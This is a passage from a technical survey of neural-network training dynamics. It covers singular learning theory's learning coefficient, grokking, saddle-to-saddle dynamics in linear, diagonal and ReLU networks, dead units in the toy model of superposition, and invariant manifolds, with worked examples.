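Chen and colleagues apply the hypothesis only from dynamical transitions to Bayesian ones, so the missing transitions from the 5-gon to the 6-gon and from the 4(+) to the 4(++) do not refute it. They also warn that the formula holds for large n, that its constant terms are poorly understood, and that whether it works at a given sample size is an empirical question. These are good reasons not to treat the missing transitions as counterexamples, but they also mean that something else has to explain their absence.

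The formula has no term for a path, a barrier or a crossing time, and the sampling experiment shows how much this can matter. The sampler was designed to draw from the posterior, but at 4,000 data points most of its random walks started near the 5(+) and rarely left. Only one found the 6-gon, which should have held nearly all the posterior probability.

Using the formula to explain training also requires relating the sample size n to the training time t. In the toy model, every run used the same 1,000 examples throughout. At that sample size the 6-gon already has the largest share of the posterior, so a network that followed the posterior for its data would move to the 6-gon. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) instead hypothesises that the solutions SGD favours at step t are those the posterior favours at some n that increases with t.

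For reinforcement learning, where an agent collects new data as it trains, Elliott and colleagues suggest letting n be the number of episodes processed so far. A similar count doesn't work for the toy model. With batches of 20, a run has processed 601 examples after about 30 steps, but the runs lasted 225,000 steps and stayed on some plateaus for a large part of that time. Counting only distinct examples doesn't help, since n would stop at 1,000 after the first pass through the data. n would have to grow much more slowly with the number of steps, and nobody has derived such a relation.

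Researchers who use the theory acknowledge this gap. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) attributes the resemblance between SGD and the posterior to an "as-yet-unknown principle". *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, lists the connection as an open problem. Elliott and colleagues say that the relation between the posterior and SGD has not yet been characterised.

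Most tests since 2023 have examined a weaker consequence of the hypothesis, that λ should rise when the loss drops. Researchers have found examples in transformers and in a reinforcement-learning agent. A direct test would identify both ends of a transition in training, then sample the posterior to see whether it shifts between the same two regions. No such test or direct refutation appears to have been published for a network larger than the toy model.

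### Grokking, where λ falls

In grokking, or delayed generalisation, λ seems to change in the opposite direction. The network fits its training data early, performs badly on new data for a long time, and then improves sharply. The training loss is close to zero before and after the improvement, so there is little loss left to trade for complexity.

Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, studied networks that learn to add two numbers modulo a prime p, using a single layer of K hidden units that square their input. They propose that the network moves from a memorising solution with high λ to a generalising solution with low λ. If two solutions have equal training loss, the one with lower λ has more posterior probability once n is large.

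Each hidden unit has 2p incoming weights and p outgoing weights. If the incoming weights are multiplied by some number and the outgoing weights divided by its square, the network's output doesn't change, so one of these 3p directions has no effect on the loss. The remaining directions contribute 1/2 each. For a typical generalising solution, this gives

λ = K(3p − 1)/2,

provided that K isn't too large. For the memorising solution, Cullen and colleagues assume that the hidden weights stay frozen at their random initial values while the output weights fit the data. If K is larger than 2p − 1 but much smaller than p², λ then lies between p(2p − 1)/2 and pK/2.

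These formulas do not support the proposed direction. In the main experiment p was 53 and K was 1,024, which gives a λ of 80,896 for the generalising solution and at most 27,136 for the memorising one. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the second figure leaves out the hidden weights. Cullen and colleagues also note that a trained network may behave as if it had fewer distinct hidden units, which would lower its λ, though it would need to behave as if it had 343 or fewer for its λ to fall below the upper limit for memorisation. However, they found that λ at the end of training grew in proportion to K, and they take this as evidence that the wider networks are not just smaller ones with redundant units added.

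The evidence for a fall in λ therefore comes from the training runs. Averaged over 100 random seeds, the estimate of λ rose to a peak and then fell, while accuracy on the training data hardly changed and accuracy on new data rose sharply. The estimate tracks the onset of generalisation even though it uses only the training data. A standard measure of total curvature peaked at about the same time, but it began to rise again after accuracy had levelled off, while the estimate of λ kept falling.

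A transition that lowers λ without raising the loss is a potential counterexample to the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. If we ignore constants, the generalising solution would be more probable than the memorising one at every sample size, so the posterior would never switch between them. But the constants could produce a switch, and Cullen and colleagues did not sample the posterior or show that the network was near a critical point before and after the transition. If their estimates are right, their results do show that a sharp change during training can happen without a rise in λ.

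Cullen and colleagues use λ to rank the solutions, which explains less about how the network gets from one to the other. They attribute the timing of the move to the dynamics of optimisation, which they measure but don't derive. They also trained the networks with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which can push a network through a region of near-zero loss whether or not the volume around it is larger. We would expect λ to fall along the way if SGD favoured larger volumes, but a fall doesn't show that volume caused the move.

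In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) tested the hypothesis that the time a transition takes depends exponentially on the change in free energy. Of 500 networks trained on addition modulo 53, 168 grokked. Their transition times showed the expected trend, but the fit explained little of the variation. In 60 runs of the toy model of superposition, the direction of the trend depended on the method used to detect transitions, and Lakkapragada judged the result inconclusive.

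The hypothesis draws on the Arrhenius law in chemistry, which relates a reaction's speed to temperature and to the energy barrier that molecules must cross. A reaction can release a lot of energy and still be slow if its barrier is high. Lakkapragada tested the hypothesis using the difference in free energy between the two ends of a transition, and left a method for estimating the barrier between them to future work.

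## Why does training pass over critical points of intermediate loss?

We can use free energy to compare the two ends of a transition, but training also needs a path between them. In small networks, we can often calculate which paths exist and which one a run takes. Training passes over some critical points of intermediate loss because no path leads to them, and others because it reaches the path too slowly to follow it.

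### When a path exists

Gradient flow can go from critical point A to critical point B only if A's unstable manifold meets B's stable manifold. B must also have lower loss than A, but that is not sufficient. For example, a local minimum has no unstable manifold, so no noise-free path leaves it, even if other critical points have lower loss.

The condition concerns trajectories that begin exactly at a critical point, whereas real runs only pass close to one. A run slows down near a saddle if it starts close enough to the saddle's stable manifold. So to predict the plateaus, we need to know which paths exist and which of them a run from a typical starting point follows closely.

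### Many routes out of one saddle

In deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several weight matrices in a row, the existence of a path between two saddles does little to predict whether training will take it. Such a network learns the singular values of the data, each of which measures the strength of one independent pattern linking inputs to outputs. As described earlier, Wendin and Altafini construct a path of falling loss from one saddle to another whenever the network has learned all the same singular values at the second as at the first, plus at least one more. If the network has learned k of d distinct singular values at a saddle, 2^(d−k) − 1 larger sets contain those k, so the saddle has at least that many destinations. With ten singular values, the saddle at the origin, where the network has learned none of them, has at least 1,023.

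Suppose the singular values are 3, 2 and 1, and a separate two-weight network learns each one. The loss is half the sum of the squares of the values not yet learned.

| Learned so far | Loss | Visited from a small, equal start |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 7 | yes |
| 1 | 6.5 | no |
| 2 | 5 | no |
| 2 and 1 | 4.5 | no |
| 3 | 2.5 | yes |
| 3 and 1 | 2 | no |
| 3 and 2 | 0.5 | yes |
| all three | 0 | yes |

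The first drop in loss passes over three critical points, although a path leads from the origin to each of them. If all three networks start at the same small value a, the time each one spends near the origin is inversely proportional to its target, as before. The network with the largest singular value therefore leaves first, and the others follow in decreasing order of singular value.

How closely the run approaches a saddle depends on how much faster the network learns one singular value than the next. When the network has learned the singular value 3, the weights for 2 have grown to about a^(1/3), which is 0.046 for a = 0.0001, so the run comes near the saddle and the loss levels off. If the second singular value were 2.9 instead of 2, its weights would already have reached about 0.7, and there would be no plateau between the two, even though the saddle would still exist.

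The starting point also matters. Wendin and Altafini report that networks initialized away from the origin learn all the singular values simultaneously, and faster. Even close to the origin, the order of learning depends more on the starting weights in deeper networks. In the earlier pair of two-weight networks with targets 2 and 1, the smaller target came first only if its weights started about 100 times as large. With three weights in each network, the time to leave the origin is about 1/(σa), so the smaller target comes first if its weights start just over twice as large. Random differences between starting weights can then easily change which saddle a run visits.

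### A race with a running total

The singular values in these examples do not interact. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks*, by Scott Pesme and Nicolas Flammarion, covers a case where they do, and gives an algorithm that predicts every saddle along the training path. The network is a linear regression that multiplies each input xᵢ by a coefficient βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ. Each coefficient is a two-weight network, but correlations between the inputs make the gradient for one coefficient depend on the others.

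Every vᵢ starts at zero and every uᵢ at √2·α, where α is small. Let gᵢ = −∂L/∂βᵢ, the rate at which the loss would fall if βᵢ increased. Gradient flow gives duᵢ/dt = gᵢvᵢ and dvᵢ/dt = gᵢuᵢ. If Gᵢ is the total of gᵢ over the time elapsed so far, then uᵢ + vᵢ has grown by a factor of exp(Gᵢ) and uᵢ − vᵢ has shrunk by the same factor. It follows that

βᵢ = (α²/2)·(exp(2Gᵢ) − exp(−2Gᵢ)).

This behaves almost like a switch. For α = 0.0001, the coefficient is only 0.00005 when G is 4.6, but 0.5 when G is 9.2. The threshold is ln(1/α), and it is convenient to measure both G and time in multiples of this number. Let s be the rescaled total. A coefficient can be positive only when s = 1 and negative only when s = −1, and it is zero in between. As α goes to zero, Pesme and Flammarion prove that the flow follows these steps:

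1. At the current saddle, compute the gradient and let each sᵢ change at the constant rate gᵢ.
2. Wait until one of the totals is about to leave the range from −1 to 1.
3. Jump to the coefficients with the lowest loss among those whose signs the totals allow.
4. Repeat until the gradient is zero.

Their illustration has two inputs. The loss is L(β) = ½‖Xβ − y‖², where X holds the inputs and y the targets, so g = Xᵀy − XᵀXβ. They also divide by the number of examples, which only rescales time. In the example, XᵀX = ((1, 0.2), (0.2, 0.1)) and Xᵀy = (0.2, 0.16). The paper prints the bottom-right entry of XᵀX as −0.2, but a diagonal entry of XᵀX can't be negative, and 0.1 fits the saddles they list, which are (0, 0), (0.2, 0) and (0, 1.6). The minimum is at (−0.2, 2).

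At the origin, the totals grow at rates 0.2 and 0.16. The first reaches 1 at t = 5, when the second is at 0.8, and the flow jumps to (0.2, 0). At that point g is (0, 0.12), so the second total takes another 0.2/0.12 = 1.67 units of time to reach 1, at t = 6.67.

Both coefficients can now be positive, but neither can be negative, which rules out the minimum. The lowest loss without a negative coefficient is at (0, 1.6), so the first coefficient returns to zero. At this saddle g is (−0.12, 0). The first total has to fall from 1 to −1, which takes 16.67 units of time, and the flow reaches the minimum at t = 23.33.

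If Xᵀy is changed to (0.15, 0.16) and everything else stays the same, the single-input saddles are (0.15, 0) and (0, 1.6), and the minimum moves to (−0.28, 2.17). The second total reaches 1 at t = 6.25, when the first total is only 0.94. The flow jumps straight to (0, 1.6), where g is (−0.17, 0). The first total falls to −1 after another 11.40 units of time, and the flow jumps to the minimum at t = 17.65.

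| | Xᵀy = (0.2, 0.16) | Xᵀy = (0.15, 0.16) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss at the origin | 0.140 | 0.152 |
| Loss with only input 1 in use | 0.120, visited from t = 5 | 0.141, passed over |
| Loss with only input 2 in use | 0.012, visited from t = 6.67 | 0.024, visited from t = 6.25 |
| Loss at the minimum | 0, reached at t = 23.33 | 0, reached at t = 17.65 |

In the second case, the run skips a saddle of intermediate loss, even though a path leads there from the origin. The run would follow that path if u₂ and v₂ started at exactly zero. When the weights for both inputs start equal, the second input is learned slightly sooner than the first.

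A different initialization can reverse this result without changing the loss function or its set of critical points. If α = 0.0001 and u₁ starts ten times as large as u₂, the threshold for the first coefficient drops from 1 to 0.75. That coefficient then switches on at t = 5, and the run stays at (0.15, 0) until t = 6.54, when it moves to (0, 1.6).

By contrast, no path leads from the origin to the minimum in either version of the example. The origin's unstable manifold consists of settings with u₁ = v₁ and u₂ = v₂, because the differences u₁ − v₁ and u₂ − v₂ shrink. Both coefficients are then squares, so they can't be negative, but the minimum has a negative first coefficient. Gradient flow from near the origin therefore has to pass near another saddle before it reaches the minimum, even though the minimum has the lowest loss.

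In the step from (0.2, 0) to (0, 1.6) in the first version, input 1 drops out as input 2 comes into use. When two networks are independent, gradient flow can't undo what one of them has learned. But here the inputs are correlated, and the second coefficient makes a positive first coefficient harmful. Gradient flow can therefore sometimes exchange one input for another.

### Why the steepest direction does not always win

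Pesme and Flammarion point out that their algorithm is inconsistent with the common belief that a run always leaves a saddle in the direction of most negative curvature, where the loss bends downwards most strongly. Suppose that a run arrives at a saddle with totals of 0.9 for one unused input and 0.2 for another, and that these grow at rates of 0.05 and 0.1. The second input has the more negative curvature, but the first reaches the threshold of 1 sooner, after 2 units of time rather than 8. The totals depend on all the earlier saddles, so two runs at the same saddle can leave it by different routes.

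If the inputs are nearly uncorrelated and the true coefficients differ enough in size, the coefficients become nonzero one at a time, from largest to smallest, and none returns to zero. A run that learns ten coefficients therefore visits 11 of the 1,024 critical points that those ten inputs allow.

The theorem applies in the limit as α goes to zero and gives no error estimate for a particular α. In their experiments, Pesme and Flammarion found that agreement with the theorem worsened quickly after each saddle. But training doesn't need a vanishingly small α to skip the saddle in the second example. In a numerical integration with α = 0.0001, the first coefficient rises to only about 0.05, a third of its value at (0.15, 0), and then falls as the second takes over.

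### Routes that take too long

Training may take impractically long to find a way out of a saddle. Abbe, Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD Learning on Neural Networks*, relate this time to how hierarchical the target function is. Suppose there are d inputs, each +1 or −1 at random, and the target depends on only a few of them. The function x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ is easy to learn in steps, because each term adds one new input to those already in use. The product x₁x₂x₃ alone has no such first step, because any two of its inputs give no information about its value without the third.

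The leap of a function is the largest number of new inputs that any one term adds, when the terms are ordered to make that number as small as possible. It is 1 for the sum and 3 for the product. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that the time SGD needs grows like d^max(leap, 2), apart from logarithmic factors. At d = 100, this gives 10,000 for a leap of 1 or 2, a million for a leap of 3 and 100 million for a leap of 4, ignoring constant factors. They prove a version of the conjecture for a class of functions of Gaussian inputs and two-layer networks, under additional technical assumptions about how SGD is run. In these cases, training goes from saddle to saddle as the network learns the relevant inputs.

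The target x₁ + 10x₂x₃x₄ shows how a leap can make training skip a critical point of intermediate loss. The squared error is 101 when the network has learned nothing, 100 when it has learned only x₁, and 1 when it has learned only the product. The product accounts for almost all the error, but it has a leap of 3, and for large d the network learns x₁ long before it learns the product. The loss goes from 101 to 100, stays there for most of the run, and eventually drops to 0 without a plateau at 1. If training stops early, it looks as though the network can't make the second transition.

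The toy model of superposition has only six inputs, so a scaling law in the number of inputs does little to explain its missing transitions, which have a more local cause.

### Units that receive no gradient

In the toy model, a spare unit with a negative bias and a short arrow is dead. Its output stays at zero under small changes to the arrow or the bias, so the unit's own error contributes no gradient to either.

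At the 5-gon, a short sixth arrow also gets no gradient through the other units. When the sixth unit's input is active, the hidden layer holds a multiple of its arrow, but negative biases keep the other five units at zero as long as the arrow is shorter than 0.282/1.170, or about 0.24. No training example then moves the sixth unit, and random batches don't change this unless they move the other arrows enough to activate it.

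Chen and colleagues prove that near the 5-gon, H equals the loss of the five-input model plus a constant 1 for the ignored input. They also show that H curves upwards in every direction that is not flat. The 5-gon is therefore a local minimum with a flat bottom. It has no unstable manifold, and no noise-free path leads from it to the 6-gon.

Gradient flow starting at the 5(+) doesn't reach the 6-gon either, although the 5(+)'s sixth unit is live. Chen and colleagues computed the second derivatives there and found that the loss curves upward in every direction except rotation of the whole figure, so the 5(+) is also a local minimum. Gradient flow reaches the 6-gon only from starting points in its basin.

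By the same argument, the transition from the 5-gon to the 5(+) should be impossible, but Chen and colleagues list it as observed, and it remains unexplained. A sixth bias slightly above zero during the plateau would not explain it, because the loss formula implies that gradient descent at their learning rate would bring such a bias close to 1/12 within a few hundred steps, out of 225,000 or more.

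At the standard 4-gon, the spare arrows do receive a gradient, but it shrinks them back to zero. The four corners have zero bias, so they respond to even a short fifth arrow, and this response raises H by the square of the arrow's length. The fifth unit's negative bias still receives no gradient, so gradient flow cannot go from the 4-gon to the 5-gon.

The same argument applies to every 4-gon without a plus sign. A dead unit contributes exactly 1 to H, and a small change can't revive it. A working corner contributes 0, the least possible. No nearby setting has a lower loss, so the 4-gon, the 4(−), the 4(−−) and the two with more dead corners are all local minima. This is why the first three observed chains end when the last plus sign disappears.

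### How a spare unit fills a vacant corner

The 4(+−) has three working corners, one vacant corner, and a live spare unit that outputs a constant 1/12. Suppose that the dead units have arrows of length zero. Point the live spare unit's arrow at the vacant corner, let its length l grow from 0 to 1, and lower its bias to (1 − l²)/12 along the way. By the loss formula, the unit's contribution to H is then at most

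(7/8)·(1 − l²)²,

which shrinks from 7/8 to 0. No other unit responds to the new arrow, because the neighbouring corners are at right angles to it and the remaining one is opposite. The total falls from 2.875 to 2, and the network arrives at the standard 4-gon without crossing a barrier.

Chen and colleagues classify the 4(+−) as a critical point whatever the length of the dead corner's arrow, within the limit set by its bias. Their loss formula doesn't quite support this. The dead corner outputs 1/12 on inputs for which it should output zero, and it can reduce this error by turning its arrow away from the working corners. If nothing balances the three working arrows, H falls by about 1/4 per unit of length as the dead arrow grows towards the gap. In L the slope is only 0.014, so training can still plateau there. If the dead arrow has length 1, it balances the others and the slope vanishes.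 The point is then a saddle, because the dead arrow can shorten without raising the loss, which restores the slope.

The same calculation gives a path of falling loss for all six observed transitions between 4-gons. In each, a live spare unit fills a vacant corner, which removes one plus sign and one minus sign from the label. The calculation also explains why these transitions pass over some levels. Going from the 4(+−) to the 4(++−) would require a dead unit to acquire a positive bias, but a dead unit receives no gradient. Going from the 4(++−) to the 4-gon rather than the 4(+) would require one spare unit to fill the corner while the other lost its positive bias. That bias is already at its best value, and the first unit's move does not push it away.

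### The barrier between the 4(+) and the 5-gon

The transition from the 4(+) to the 5-gon is the best documented in the toy model. The 4(+) has a live spare unit but no vacant corner, so a fifth weight vector has to fit between the other four. The question is whether the 4(+) has an unstable direction that leads to the 5-gon.

If the square is held fixed and the fifth arrow has a small length l, H rises by 1.25·l². The arrow's own unit adds l²/4, and the corners that respond to the fifth input add l². H still rises, though by less, in a hand calculation that lets the rest of the network adjust. The corners can take on slightly negative biases, which make them less sensitive to the new arrow, and they can crowd together on the far side. The 4(+) therefore appears to be a local minimum of the exact loss, and gradient flow would stay there.

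The barrier is very low, about 0.0005 in L by the same calculation, with its top near an arrow length of 0.2. Beyond that, the loss falls by 0.035 on the way to the 5-gon, about seventy times the height of the barrier.

Minibatch noise could carry a run over such a small rise, but it may not be necessary, because the loss on the 1,000 training examples differs slightly from the exact loss. At the exact 4(+), the slope for the fifth arrow is zero because the effects of the four corner arrows cancel. In a finite sample, the four inputs don't appear equally often or with equal strength, so the cancellation is imperfect. With 1,000 examples, the remaining slope is typically about 0.0025 in L per unit of length. Over a length of 0.2, this changes the loss by 0.0005, which is the full height of the barrier. On some training sets, there may therefore be a downhill path from the 4(+) to the 5-gon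 that doesn't exist in the exact loss.

The published runs don't distinguish between these two explanations. One run by Neubauer and Assis reached a pentagon from a 4-gon without minibatch noise, but it used different data and momentum. A direct test would start at the 4(+) and run gradient descent on all 1,000 examples at once. If the run still reached the 5-gon, the finite sample would be enough to explain the transition. If it stayed at the 4(+) on most training sets, noise would be the more likely cause.

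## How do symmetry and architecture limit the available paths?

The dead units of the toy model stay dead because no training example gives them a gradient, which depends on the data. Other restrictions hold for any data. If two hidden units have the same weights, training changes both in the same way, so they stay identical. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) bases its explanation of stepwise training on this fact. In its account, training moves from a solution that needs h units to one that needs h + 1, along a path on which all the other units stay redundant.

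### Narrow networks inside wide ones

Zhang and colleagues consider a layer in which H units add up their contributions. With one hidden layer, the network is

f(x) = v₁φ(x; u₁) + … + v_H φ(x; u_H),

where uᵢ holds the incoming weights of unit i, vᵢ holds its outgoing weights, and φ is the same function for every unit. A unit can be an ordinary hidden neuron, a convolutional kernel (a small filter applied at every position of an image) or an attention head (a component of a transformer that combines information from different positions in the input).

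We can turn a critical point of a network with H − 1 units into a critical point of a network with H units by duplicating one unit and splitting its outgoing weights, so that one copy gets a share γ and the other gets 1 − γ. The network's output doesn't change. Each copy's outgoing weights have the same gradient as the original unit's, and its incoming weights have the original gradient multiplied by γ or 1 − γ. The original gradients are zero, so the new ones are too.

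If φ is zero whenever the incoming weights are zero, we can also add a unit whose weights are all zero. Fukumizu and Amari found these two constructions in 2000, and Zhang and colleagues add two more. If a unit's output scales in proportion to its incoming weights, as with ReLU, the new unit can be a rescaled copy of an existing one, and in a linear network it can be any linear combination of the existing ones. The saddles that training visits have zero, proportional or linearly dependent units rather than plain duplicates.

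The best solution of a one-unit network is therefore a critical point of every wider network of the same kind, even if its loss is high. In deep linear networks, it is a saddle whenever the wider network can reach a lower loss. In other architectures, the same holds under mild conditions, but the point can also be a local minimum.

### Units that cannot separate

For squared error and a single output, let r(x) be the target minus the output. Gradient flow then gives

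dvᵢ/dt = mean of r(x)·φ(x; uᵢ),

duᵢ/dt = mean of r(x)·vᵢ·∇φ(x; uᵢ),

where the mean runs over the training data. If uᵢ = uⱼ and vᵢ = vⱼ, the right-hand sides are the same for i and j. The difference between the two units therefore has zero velocity, and it stays at zero.

The other cases work in much the same way. A unit with zero weights stays at zero because vᵢ gets no gradient when the unit's output is zero, and uᵢ gets none when vᵢ is zero. Proportional ReLU units keep their ratio, and linear units keep any linear dependence.

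Each of these conditions defines an invariant manifold, a set of parameters that training cannot leave once exactly on it. Each also makes one unit redundant. For example, two equal units compute the same function as one unit with twice the outgoing weights. Zhang and colleagues call the number of units that remain after removing the redundant ones the effective width. If a thousand units start with identical weights, the effective width stays at one, and the network never does better than one with a single unit.

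The conditions are linear equations in the weights, and the proof works for any set of examples, so a step of SGD also preserves them, whatever the batch and step size. If φ is smooth, gradient flow that starts outside an invariant manifold can approach it but can't reach it in finite time, because the flow run backwards would then have to leave the manifold.

### Which invariant sets an architecture forces

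In *Architecture Induces Structural Invariant Manifolds of Neural Network Training Dynamics*, Zhao, Luo and Zhang (2025) ask which sets, which they call structural invariant manifolds, confine gradient flow for every dataset and loss function. The velocity of gradient flow is a weighted sum of the gradients of the network's output at the training inputs. The data and the loss determine the inputs and their weights, while the architecture determines the gradient at each input.

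The orbit of a parameter setting is the set of points we can reach from it by following these output gradients forwards or backwards, for any inputs, in any order and for any length of time. Zhao and colleagues prove that a manifold is structurally invariant exactly when it consists of whole orbits.

For two-layer networks with a generic smooth activation function, all structural invariant manifolds provably come from symmetries of the network, such as swapping two units. A small example is a₁·exp(w₁x) + a₂·exp(w₂x), which has four parameters and only three structural invariant manifolds: the whole space, the set where the two units are equal, and everything outside that set. A model that is linear in its parameters, with linearly independent terms, has only one, the whole space.

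The proof requires an analytic activation function that is not a polynomial. This excludes ReLU and the linear and quadratic networks whose training Zhang, Saxe and Latham analyse. For deep networks, Zhao and colleagues construct a large family of invariant sets but do not show that it includes all of them.

A run that starts with slightly different units can go around the set where those units are equal, so this set restricts a random start less than we might expect. With d inputs and one output, two equal units have the same d input weights and the same output weight, so the set has d + 1 fewer dimensions than the full parameter space. A flat set with at least two fewer dimensions than the space around it does not divide that space, just as a line does not divide three-dimensional space.

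Some invariant sets do act as walls, such as the line w₁ = −w₂ between the two basins of the two-weight network. Swapping the two weights and reversing both signs keeps their product the same and leaves only the points on this line unchanged.

### From one saddle to the next

A small change to the weights at a saddle of effective width h can break exactly one of the conditions that make units redundant. This puts the network on an invariant manifold of effective width h + 1, and gradient flow keeps it there. The loss falls until the network approaches a critical point on that manifold. If h + 1 units can't fit the data, this point is typically another saddle of the full network, and the process can repeat.

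The argument establishes that a path exists, but there may be others. A change that breaks two conditions at once leads to effective width h + 2. The argument also doesn't determine which critical point training approaches, which Zhang and colleagues describe as a non-trivial open problem. In a linear network with ten distinct singular values, the critical points of effective width 1 implement ten different functions, and those of effective width 5 implement 252.

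The new unit may even replace an old one, as when input 2 replaced input 1 in Pesme and Flammarion's diagonal linear network. The network used both inputs along the path, but only one at each end.

### Why training stays near a narrow path

Random initialization slightly violates every condition, so the weights are never exactly on a narrow manifold during training. They can still stay near one if some components of the weights grow much faster than the rest.

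Consider a two-layer linear network whose initial weights have a small scale ε. At first its output is negligible, and the weights approximately obey

dvᵢ/dt = Σuᵢ and duᵢ/dt = Σᵀvᵢ,

where Σ is the matrix of average products between target outputs and inputs. Let s₁ > s₂ > … be its singular values. In every unit, the part of the weights along the k-th pair of singular vectors grows like ε·exp(s_k·t). The leading part reaches order one at about t = ln(1/ε)/s₁. By then the next part has reached about

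ε·exp(s₂·ln(1/ε)/s₁) = ε^(1 − s₂/s₁).

If this number is small, all the units point in nearly the same direction, so the network is near the invariant manifold of effective width one. The separate two-weight networks in the earlier examples obey the same formula, but each singular value had its own weights from the start, whereas in a fully connected network the growth aligns the units.

| s₂/s₁ | Second part when ε = 0.001 | Second part when ε = 0.000001 |
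|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.66 |

With ε = 0.001 and a ratio of 0.5, the second part is still at 0.03 when the first has grown, so the run comes close to the intermediate saddle and the loss levels off. With a ratio of 0.97, the second part is already at about 0.8 by then, and training skips the saddle. If s₁ = 1 and the inputs are uncorrelated, the second part needs another 6.9 units of time to grow in the first case but only 0.2 in the second. A single drop in loss takes nearly 2 units, so the two drops merge in the second case.

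A smaller initialization would restore the plateau in principle, but holding the second part at 0.03 with a ratio of 0.97 would require an ε of about 10⁻⁵⁰, which is too small for standard single-precision numbers. If several directions share the largest singular value exactly, they grow together at any ε, and the effective width rises by that many units at once.

Networks that are quadratic in their incoming weights separate units instead of directions. This class includes linear self-attention, a simplified attention layer in which the key and query weights multiply each other. The simplest equation of this kind is dv/dt = v², with the solution

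v(t) = 1/(1/v(0) − t).

Suppose two units start at 0.002 and 0.001. The first reaches 1 at t = 499, when the second is still at about 0.002. If both grew exponentially at the same rate, the second would have reached 0.5 by then. Even if the units start at 0.00100 and 0.00099, the second is only at 0.09 when the first reaches 1.

Zhang and colleagues derive the same behaviour for quadratic networks with several inputs. When one unit has grown to order one, the others are still of order ε, so the network is near the manifold on which all the others are zero. At the plateaus of a quadratic network, a few units are therefore active and the rest are almost zero, whereas in a linear network most units are active but nearly proportional to each other.

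### Predictions and experiments

Zhang and colleagues trained six kinds of small network on tasks that needed two effective units. Four were fully connected or convolutional networks, each with 50 linear or ReLU units. The other two, a linear self-attention model and a network with quadratic units, had 10 units each. In every case the loss paused at one intermediate plateau, where the weights matched a solution with one effective unit. The tasks were very simple, and the two ReLU networks had only two and four training examples. Deeper versions of the six networks also paused once on the way to a solution with two effective units in the first layer.

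The two growth mechanisms lead to different predictions, which Zhang and colleagues checked in simulations with three singular values.

| Change | Linear network | Linear self-attention |
|---|---|---|
| More units | Almost no effect | Shorter plateaus |
| Singular values closer together | Shorter plateaus | Shorter plateaus |
| Singular values equal | Only the first plateau remains | Later plateaus shorten but remain |
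| Larger random initial weights | Shorter plateaus | Shorter plateaus |

The attention model has shorter plateaus when it has more units, because the largest initial values in a bigger random sample are closer together, so the leading unit starts less far ahead of the others.

Another experiment separates closeness to a saddle from closeness to an invariant manifold. Zhang and colleagues started linear networks with large low-rank weights plus a small perturbation, which put them far from any saddle but near a manifold of low effective width. The loss fell immediately, with no initial plateau, but levelled off at later plateaus. A run can therefore visit saddles without starting near one.

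They also trained networks with 1,000 hidden units to tell apart images of two handwritten digits, using ordinary minibatch training. The first and second singular values of the weight matrix grew at the first and second drops in the loss, while the third stayed close to zero. The plateau between the drops was longer for digits that are harder to distinguish. In the linear network, the singular value that governs the escape from this plateau is 3.90 for the digits 0 and 1, but only 1.38 for 3 and 5.

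With the activation function tanh, the explanation holds only for the first drop. Near zero, tanh is almost linear, so small weights line up as they do in a linear network. Once the weights are larger, one tanh unit can no longer replace two with proportional input weights, and rank-one weights do not form an invariant manifold, so nothing guides training towards a saddle with one effective unit. By contrast, a unit that computes z·tanh(z) from its weighted input z is approximately quadratic near zero, and networks of such units show the expected plateaus.

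### What has a proof

The results on embedded critical points and invariant manifolds are proved for both shallow and deep networks. The growth estimate for linear networks is also proved, but only for simplified equations that omit the network's output, and these become inaccurate as the leading part reaches order one. The estimate for quadratic networks has the same limitation. For ReLU units and higher-degree polynomials, Zhang and colleagues only conjecture which parts grow first.

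They describe the remaining steps as heuristic. These steps go from growth near a manifold to arrival at a saddle on it, and then to the same process at the next saddle. It is not known how close a run must be to a manifold to reach a critical point there before drifting away. Zhao and colleagues note that a closer start keeps the network's complexity low for longer, but the gain can be small. If the distance from the manifold grows exponentially, starting ten times closer adds only a fixed amount of time.

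Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021) introduced the term saddle-to-saddle dynamics in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, which has a similar gap. They studied the limit in which the random initial weights shrink to zero. They prove that gradient flow leaves the origin along a path that a network with one unit per layer could follow, and that it comes arbitrarily close to a saddle where every weight matrix has rank one. With two or three weight matrices, this happens with probability one. With more, they prove a probability of at least one half, because they couldn't rule out that a run gets stuck near the origin, and they conjecture that it is one.

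Their main conjecture is that the run then visits saddles of increasing rank until it reaches a global minimum. They give two reasons why the proof doesn't extend to the later saddles. First, the run might approach a later saddle along an exceptional direction, because a random start rules this out only for the first saddle. Second, in networks with three or more weight matrices, the later saddles differ in shape from the one at the origin, where the loss is flat to second order in every direction. Near a later saddle, the loss curves upwards in some directions and is flat to second order in those that lead out.

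Parts of this picture now have proofs. Pesme and Flammarion's theorem covers the whole path for diagonal networks. *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) extends it to deeper diagonal networks with generic starting directions and identifies structural invariant manifolds as the key mechanism. For two-layer fully connected linear networks, earlier proofs needed uncorrelated inputs and specially aligned initial weights, and *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) still stated the rank-by-rank sequence as a conjecture.

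*Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) derives the sequence from a closed-form solution for a two-layer model. Each saddle approximates the same matrix by keeping only its largest singular values. As in the two-weight network, the time spent near each saddle grows logarithmically as the initial scale shrinks. The derivation settles the conjecture for that model but not for every convex loss that Jacot and colleagues allow. The full sequence appears to be unproved for networks with three or more weight matrices, and *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) lists the whole course of training in deeper networks as an open problem.

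### The first step in deep ReLU networks

Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, analyse how a deep ReLU network leaves the origin. While the weights are tiny, their overall direction settles before their size has grown much, and they then grow along that direction. Bantzis and colleagues prove that in the direction of fastest escape, the deeper layers are close to rank one. In layer ℓ, the second singular value is smaller than the first by a factor of order ℓ^(1/4).

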